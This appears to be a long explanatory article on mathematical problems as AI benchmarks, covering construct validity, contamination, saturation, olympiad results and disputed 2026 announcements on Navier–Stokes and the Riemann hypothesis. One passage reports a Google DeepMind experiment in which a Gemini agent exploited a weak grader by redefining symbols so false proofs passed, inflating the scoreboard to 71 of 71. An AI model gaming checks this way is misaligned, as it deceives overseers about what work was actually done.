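# Mathematical problems and puzzles as AI benchmarks, and what they tell the public about machine intelligence

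## Background: benchmarks, open problems and machine intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies test their systems on mathematical problems and publish the results as evidence of what the systems can do. Most of these systems, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The problems range from school exercises to questions that mathematicians had left unanswered for more than a century. Mathematics suits testers because an answer is usually right or wrong, and because most people already regard skill at it as a sign of intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether success on these problems means the same thing in a computer as it would in a person.

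### What a benchmark measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed task or set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the thing the tester wants to know about. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which means an answer counts as correct only if it matches the stored one.

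Nobody can measure reasoning directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American school competition that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high AIME score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Only 53% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check. Across many models, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, geography trivia. If they don't, the two benchmarks may only be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

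The problem is worst for claims about *general intelligence*, the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A teenager who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, so nobody bothers to test that. *Human projection* is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. It often fails because AI systems show *jagged performance*, succeeding at tasks that people find hard and failing at tasks that people find easy. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, described the models of 2025 this way in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In his view, virtually no trained person would make so many basic errors while also coming up with subtle, original and correct ideas.

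A benchmark can also become less reliable over time. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a test's answers or close variants of them. This can happen unintentionally, because developers gather training text in bulk and popular tests end up in it. Models score significantly lower on new questions written in the style of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies even when no answers leak. Developers keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular test, so over time the techniques come to fit that test in particular.

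A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference one would expect from chance alone. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from near 0 (the test separates the top models well) to 1 (it doesn't separate them at all). On an imaginary 500-question test where the best model scores 99% and the fifth-best 97%, R is about 0.5 under their default settings and the index is about 0.8, which they class as high. With scores of 90% and 60%, the index falls to about 0.002. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined showed saturation. The index can also be high when the top models all have similarly low scores, which Akhtar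 and colleagues call stagnation. In that case, it shows only that current models do about equally badly.

Companies tend to stop reporting scores on tests that are no longer useful. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without a score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Developers may also leave out a score for other reasons, such as cost.

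### Four kinds of mathematical test

Mathematical tests differ mainly in who has the answer before the test begins.

The examiner already has the answers to an exam, and often so does anyone with an internet connection. GSM8K is an easy exam, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students, is a hard one. Exams are easy to mark and their scores are easy to compare, but contamination, where a model has seen the problems or answers in training, is a constant worry.

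A puzzle also has a known answer, but solving it requires little learned knowledge. The solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule. In ARC-AGI, for example, a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule, and the solver applies it to a new grid. Puzzle-setters hope this makes memory less useful.

Some tests use research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose answers they have not published. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten such problems with their models. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The answers to such problems have had little chance to leak, and because the list is fixed, outsiders can count the failures as well as the successes.

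An *open problem* is a mathematical question that had no published answer when the attempt to solve it began. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, similar to walking downhill while building up momentum. He could not prove that the method always settles at the lowest point rather than swinging back and forth around it forever. The question stayed open for 42 years. According to Quanta Magazine, Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave it to ChatGPT in October 2025. ChatGPT kept returning wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back, and after about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. The full result took a few more days.

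An open problem has no answer key to leak, but a system may still solve it through *pattern reuse*, which means retrieving, adapting or recombining solutions and methods seen in training, since an old method may settle a new question. Unlike in an exam, the person running the system usually chooses the problems, and can try many and publish only the successes. Readers therefore need the *denominator*, the number of problems or attempts behind a reported number of successes.

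The mathematicians who ran Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in early 2025 published their failures as well as their successes. The system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 problems, equaled it in 36 and fell short in eight. Reporting only the 23 improvements would have left a rather different impression. *Reporting bias* is the distortion that arises when people publish successes but not failures. Terence Tao of UCLA, who took part in the AlphaEvolve work, told Quanta that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

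AlphaEvolve also shows why it matters which system was tested. A *harness* is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls while it works on a task. In AlphaEvolve, the model, Gemini, writes short programs, and the harness "evolves" them over many rounds to find better solutions. Gemini and the harness produced the 23 improvements together, and Gemini would perform much worse if it were prompted only once.

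### Formal proof

A program can compare an exam answer with the stored one, but a person has to read a new proof and may miss an error. A *formal proof* is a proof written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Lean dates from 2013 and appeals to mathematicians because it spares them much of the repeated checking by hand, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) contrasts checking a proof in Lean with the much weaker test of asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

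The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the communities around Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it in a joint statement. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

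1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through the exported steps.

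Only the first item depends on human judgment about meaning, so it matters that the statement was in the library before the proof. Together, the checks establish that the theorem is true. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that they don't explain the proof. Proof checkers also don't record how many other problems someone tried first.

### Chess and Go as earlier tests

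Games served as AI benchmarks before mathematical problems did. In the 1960s A. S. Kronrod proposed chess as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient and because what they learn from it applies to other animals. In a draft paper, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become closer to a sport and a business.

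In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. It examined about 200 million positions a second. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, says many people saw the match as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with human intelligence. Yet IBM's website said at the time that Deep Blue did not use AI. Korf (1997) argued in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that this was plainly wrong, because searching through possible moves is one of the oldest AI techniques. Korf's explanation was that the matches were marketing and that "AI" had become a tainted label, though companies no longer see it that way.

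Probably the best judgment at the time came from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. His *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly". McDermott argued that neurons are blind too, and that any real explanation of intelligence will build it out of parts that have none. He considered Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, but too narrow, since it could win a game of chess but could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up or hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

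Deep Blue went to the Smithsonian, but IBM credits it with later uses in financial modeling, data mining and drug development. The experience of building machines that do many calculations in parallel carried over to those fields, but the skill at chess did not.

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Google DeepMind first trained it on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself, so much of its skill came from practice. Move 37 was so unexpected that Lee changed his mind about the machine and said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the match's tenth anniversary, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), claims that the win signaled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems.

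AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from scratch by playing against itself. Kasparov wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that the approach might work in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated", meaning any field where a computer can produce its own practice material. DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 is a weaker example of the approach, though Endigest, a service that summarizes company posts, presents it as one. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had already worked out. The method could be used beyond Go, but the trained AlphaGo could play only Go.

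The same language model can now solve an olympiad problem, discuss its solution, write a computer program and draft a letter, so McDermott's objection no longer applies in its simple form. The remaining question is how much a model's ability varies from one task to another.

### From word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems improved at mathematics very quickly. In 2021 grade-school word problems were a serious test for language models. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and a few months later AI systems had essentially saturated problem sets at the level of the Putnam, the hardest American undergraduate contest, according to Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture,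 a well-known question about points in the plane. On August 12 Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, told readers of Scientific American that Claude had made progress on a relative of the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis itself. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released several hundred further results in October (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706, while Torres gives 377). In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters had not expected this. Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050, and Williams notes that a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting events, had put the chance of even one more Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

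### From a problem to a public belief

A mathematical problem goes through several steps before it affects what the public believes about machine intelligence. Somebody chooses the problem, a system attempts it, somebody checks the result, a company or a researcher announces it, journalists report it, and readers interpret it. Different people control different steps, and each step can change the public's impression even when the mathematics is sound.

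The Riemann hypothesis went through all of them in a few days, at least as far as the public could see. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. The attempt took months of repeated work in which an expert guided Claude. Torres, drawing on Quanta's coverage, contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The check took about a day. Alpöge wrote that the timing of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

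People drew different conclusions from the same theorem. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." Williams, who quotes the remark, takes it seriously but allows that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

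## How companies turn a mathematical problem into a public claim

A company controls most of the steps between a mathematical problem and a headline, including the date and wording of the announcement. Between 2025 and late 2026, these announcements grew from tables of test scores to hundreds of research papers in a single day.

### Why companies choose mathematics

Outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it, especially if the company supplies a formal proof. By contrast, most readers cannot tell whether one model gives better legal advice than another, and lawyers may disagree about it too. Readers also accept that the mathematical problems are hard. Hardly anyone could write down the Navier–Stokes equations, but a journalist only has to mention that the question about them stayed open for 90 years and carries a $1 million prize.

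Companies also have technical motives. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and mathematics has a huge number of tasks that a computer can mark. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. This is a prediction about where research will lead, and solving a single problem does not test it.

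OpenAI has at different times given different reasons for its work on mathematical problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says research problems are a better test than competitions because a model has to build a whole argument in a specialized field. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, begins by saying that the company wants to give scientists better tools, then immediately offers free ChatGPT access to 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. A month later, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a third reason, that the company should "inform the world about the pace of AI progress" and about what to expect from its upcoming models. This may well be sincere, but a company would also write the same thing if it wanted to advertise a model that nobody could buy yet.

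A flawed checker can accept false proofs, though. *AI会毁掉数学吗？* ("Will AI destroy mathematics?"), a 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿), describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which this happened. Researchers told 100 Gemini agents, copies of a model that work on their own and can message one another, to find mathematically valid proofs of 71 conjectures written in formal language. In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 of them. Then one agent noticed that the automatic grader ran only a few fixed tests on the code. It redefined mathematical symbols so that hard statements became trivially true, and the grader accepted them. Within another 27 minutes, the other 34 problems all appeared as solved. About a quarter of the agents examined the false proofs, reported them, warned others or refused to continue, but the scoreboard still showed 71 out of 71.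 The Lean community's check of the statement in the Riemann proof guarded against this trick.

### Scores in model announcements

The most common mathematical claim is a number in a table of benchmark scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects all 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. It draws on press releases and company blogs, because those are what the public sees, and leaves out technical documents.

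The 2025 edition of the AIME, the American school competition, was the most popular benchmark, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements. Baack and colleagues count ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as at least partly tests of mathematics. That seems slightly generous, since one of the ten is GPQA Diamond, which by their own breakdown contains only chemistry, physics and biology questions. Still, four of the 15 consist entirely of mathematics problems, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that supposedly covers human knowledge broadly. A model that is unusually good at mathematics will therefore score well on several tests that don't have mathematics in their names.

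Beyond the popular few, companies rarely reported the same tests. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one company's releases, and 89 appeared in a single release. This makes it hard to compare two companies' models from their announcements. But the percentage counts each benchmark once, however often companies reported it. A reader would come across the AIME far more often than any of the 146, so a larger share of scores can be compared than the percentage suggests. The figure is also not evidence that companies hid bad results, because some of the tests were new or specialized, and Baack and colleagues could not see which scores the companies had measured and left out.

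Baack and colleagues also found that companies' labels were inconsistent for every benchmark the study examined. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", though the test's purpose had not changed. One author assigned the categories used as the standard and the others reviewed them, so some individual cases are open to argument. But the overall finding means that the word "reasoning" above a column of scores often reflects how a company chose to present the test, and is not a reliable description of what it measures.

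Criticism of a benchmark did little to stop companies from citing it. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in that year's model announcements came after the report.

### The 2025 olympiad

An olympiad medal is a much simpler claim than a table of scores, and it compares the model with people. On the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models each scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Scientific American reported that 26 of the 630 students scored higher, including five with perfect scores.

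The two companies reached that score differently. Google DeepMind had an arrangement with the olympiad, whose coordinators graded its answers by the same rules they used for the students. OpenAI ran its test separately, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools, and asked three former medallists to grade the proofs.

OpenAI announced its result on July 19, right after the closing ceremony, and got the first headlines, although its grading was less independent than Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind announced its own result two days later. Demis Hassabis wrote on X that his company had waited because the olympiad's board had asked AI companies to hold back until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. OpenAI researchers replied that an organizer had asked them only to wait for the end of the ceremony, which they had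 done. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI was outside the official arrangement and might never have received the fuller request.

The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that it could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, and adds that AI systems often use a "best-of-n" strategy, in which a model writes many solutions and submits the one it rates highest. Riehl compares this to several students working separately and handing in only their best answer. The comparison is fair for judging scores, but a system that can recognize its best proof without outside help has still solved the problem.

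The choice of model probably mattered more to the public, because both companies had used unreleased models. When the website MathArena gave the same problems to five publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, none produced a completely correct solution. A reader who opened ChatGPT after seeing the news was using a much weaker model than the one that had reached medal standard. Two other companies used formal proofs. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four, a silver-medal performance. Riehl notes that the questions had to suit the systems' formal language and that the systems needed days, while the students had hours.

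Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the results a "moon landing moment". In a Lean community (2025) chat on July 20, one participant proposed a tougher standard, that OpenAI should be proving conjectures within months if its techniques really carried over easily to research. The participant saw no other way to verify that they did. An OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture ten months later, before the next olympiad in July 2026, so another school medal would have added little.

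### Ten results in August 2026

OpenAI was fairly modest about its first work in research mathematics. It called its First Proof entries "attempts" and, according to ifanr, admitted that one was wrong. Before announcing the unit distance result in May 2026, OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to check the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

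On August 1 OpenAI released ten results on subjects from sphere packing to group theory. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) lists a 249-page collection of manuscripts and a Lean proof of every result. The Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder for an unproved step. The company also published what it called a model's "narration of its thinking process" for each problem.

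The most widely repeated number was the cost. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions, the small pieces of text by which companies charge for a model's work, would cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American took this as the total for all ten problems, while the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each one, which would make the total roughly $20,000. Even the higher figure leaves out the cost of the formal proofs, the people who prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the training of the model. Willison also noticed that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had tried without success.

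OpenAI first described the ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians who read the proofs objected. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that the manuscript presented the argument as original. The group theory result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge argued that those two papers showed people had been making progress.

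The critics disagreed about intent. Miller called the omissions deliberate and spoke of research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the announcement. In the version that the website Human Progress reprinted, each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing open problem. Most readers would have taken the original phrase to mean that mathematicians had been stuck, which was misleading in at least two cases, though the phrase was arguably defensible if "the main result" meant only the final theorem.

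OpenAI used mathematics to introduce its product, presenting the ten results as the work of "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* quotes a Forbes report that the company used the release to name that model family. When GPT-6 Astra came out in the week of September 8, OpenAI promoted it with results in largely the same fields, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes.

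### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The announcement of September 8, 2026 concerned a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous, ignoring its individual molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or "blowup".

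OpenAI's system proved that blowup can happen. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner, longer and faster while its total energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, two requiring a proof of smoothness and two requiring a counterexample. The result settles both counterexample versions.

OpenAI described the attempt in unusual detail. It had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, it set the model to work on all those still open and a few other problems. The harness organized the agents into groups that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some looked for a proof and others for a counterexample.

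Working on an easier problem, nearly 100 agents then found a blowup for the Euler equations after about 50 hours. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. After this result, OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the argument into a formal proof and verify it.

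The figure of 88 hours is true but easy to misread, because ten thousand agents working in parallel did more than a year of combined work every hour. People also made important decisions, including the decision to concentrate on this problem, although OpenAI attributes the proof itself to the agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is consistent with the token counts. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens went into Navier–Stokes, or $6.5 million at the same price. The result therefore shows what the model can do with enormous resources and a team deciding how to use them, which is very different from what a ChatGPT user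 would get.

OpenAI added that it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

### The dispute over credit

The rumors that OpenAI heard were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had been working together for about a year with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By August 22 they had a formally verified blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem, but had not solved the full problem. OpenAI started its effort because of partly false rumors, and it went on to solve the full problem.

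Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the pair had planned to spend more time on the writing, but decided to publish at once when they learned that word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster released a statement just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and apologized that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

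According to Scientific American, Buckmaster claimed that OpenAI had finished the work with a single prompt, sent only after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. He also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to what the two had typed into its models. If so, OpenAI would have used its customers' unpublished work to beat them to a result.

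OpenAI denies this. It wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also argued that the proofs are quite different, since its own Euler blowup needs no outside force and theirs does. It acknowledged that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem. On September 6, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had offered them a joint release, and during the discussions it offered to show them its prompts. OpenAI said it was "unlikely" that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports a firmer position, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

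Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI holds the records that would settle it. The formal proof establishes the theorem but contains no information about where the ideas came from. Both sides agree that the rumor prompted the effort. The rumor was valuable to OpenAI because knowing that experts have recently made a breakthrough on a particular problem helps a company decide where to send thousands of agents, even if it never sees any of the experts' proof.

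Both sides built on a basic strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa, then a doctoral student, began developing in 2021 with Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid. Their solutions consist of infinitely many layers that each behave well but together produce a blowup. However, the combined outside force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two of them the heroes of the story, but an announcement centered on 10,000 agents and 88 hours gives them little attention.

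The dispute may also change how mathematicians work. Axios asked whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison, warned that mathematicians now have a reason to stop sharing promising research directions.

### Hundreds of papers at once

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. News reports have sometimes confused the two numbers, and later counts differ a little, probably because OpenAI has since revised the collection. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so this time it published the number of problems tried as well as the number with papers.

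The procedure was very different from the one in September. OpenAI said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published by OpenAI, reports that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. This answers one objection to the Navier–Stokes announcement by showing that the model can solve research problems without a huge team of agents.

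The average doesn't describe the most famous result. That was a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis, avoid the outer parts of the strip where mathematicians knew they must lie. The proof excluded a quarter of the strip, while earlier work had excluded only a narrowing sliver. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours.

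Leech and colleagues examined the collection four days after its release. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, whereas all ten of the August results had one. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They also note that some of the papers depend on one another. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution, relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed yet. An error in one paper could therefore invalidate several.

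OpenAI disclosed much of this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the results by subject, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". But OpenAI published the prompts and an account of how the model reached its answer for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI called these accounts "reasoning traces" when they were compressed summaries. Because OpenAI had not released the model, other researchers could check the finished papers but could not repeat the work.

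A release of this size also shifts the work of checking results from the company to everyone else. Several mathematicians could read the unit distance proof before OpenAI announced it, but no comparable group could have read 722 papers, so the news in October covered many results that no independent expert had yet looked at. Before the release, OpenAI did take advice from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on how to publish. It promised better citations in future releases and money for workshops on the results.

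### Wording, disclosure and timing compared

OpenAI's three releases from August to October 2026 show that disclosure did not simply improve or get worse.

| Release | Results | Lean proofs | Attempts disclosed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1 | 10 problems | All 10 | No total | Early version of Astra, the "next major model" |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes, plus an Euler result | Navier–Stokes | All open Millennium problems and a few others | Unreleased, stronger than GPT-6 Astra |
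| October 6 | 372 problems, many solved only in part | 42% | About 4,000 | Unreleased, with release planned |

Ifanr describes a formula for these announcements, in which a company picks a problem with a long history, reduces the work to a few spectacular numbers, and presents the mathematics as its model's achievement. The article considers Google DeepMind and Anthropic more restrained. Google DeepMind described its mathematical system Aletheia as part of a human-directed process, and in May it stressed that mathematicians and its tools had worked together on a set of Erdős problems. Anthropic presented its August work related to the Riemann hypothesis only as progress.

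The difference is real but probably smaller than ifanr suggests. Anthropic had less to announce in August, and so less to boast about. It has also used big numbers for publicity, citing 11 days and 13 million lines of code for its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. But Anthropic has sometimes been better at disclosure. When it reported, a few days before OpenAI's August release, that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, it gave a token cost of $100,000 and quoted from the prompts. According to Willison, one prompt told the model that the researchers were "not looking for low hanging fruit". Such details let readers see how people had steered the system, which the headline figure of $2,000 did not.

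All three companies have had reason to hurry. The first company to announce gets most of the attention, so two days mattered in the olympiad dispute and about 12 hours in the Navier–Stokes dispute. OpenAI's documents also link its timing to products. Its August announcement named a model that came out five weeks later, and in October the company wrote that it was working to release the model behind the new results. None of the three announcements mentions a share sale. The unexplained constraint on the timing of Alpöge's Riemann announcement may or may not have been commercial.

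## Which problems are chosen, attempted and announced

For its October 2026 release, OpenAI stated how many problems it had tried, a number most announcements leave out. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) argues that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Tao objects that reporting is biased toward successes and that people often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human guidance, the computing cost, and how much of the solution was already in print.

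Tao's essay restates the disputed claim as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, solve some research problems with some rate of success. A typical announcement names the tool and the problem but omits the expense, the supervision and the success rate. Two people can then disagree about what AI can do without disagreeing about any fact, because they have made different assumptions about the missing details. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody knows whether an older or rival model could also have solved them.

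### From suitable problems to published results

Some areas of mathematics seem to suit language models better than others. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint site between March 1 and August 20, 2026, for disclosures that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself. Such disclosures appeared in 11.7% of papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, but in only 2.2% of papers in the analysis of partial differential equations, the field that includes the Navier–Stokes problem. The researchers note that fields also differ in their disclosure habits and in how early they try new tools. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than three weeks after the survey period ended, so low use in a field was a poor guide to what a model could do there.

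Within a field, researchers often choose problems for a model because they are convenient. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Contributors to an online library had already translated these 353 into formal language, and nobody had selected them for their importance. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements covering only seven problems, since some were parts of the same problem. The agent had unambiguously solved four of the seven. In the other three cases it had settled some of the parts, a variant, or certain readings of an ambiguous word.

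The amount of human help is harder to measure than the number of problems. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model made little progress when told that a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. Price had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each answer, and repeated this until a solution looked workable. He could not verify the mathematics himself, but Barreto helped find mathematicians who could. None of this gave the model a mathematical idea, but someone who had pasted in the same problem only once might have got nothing.

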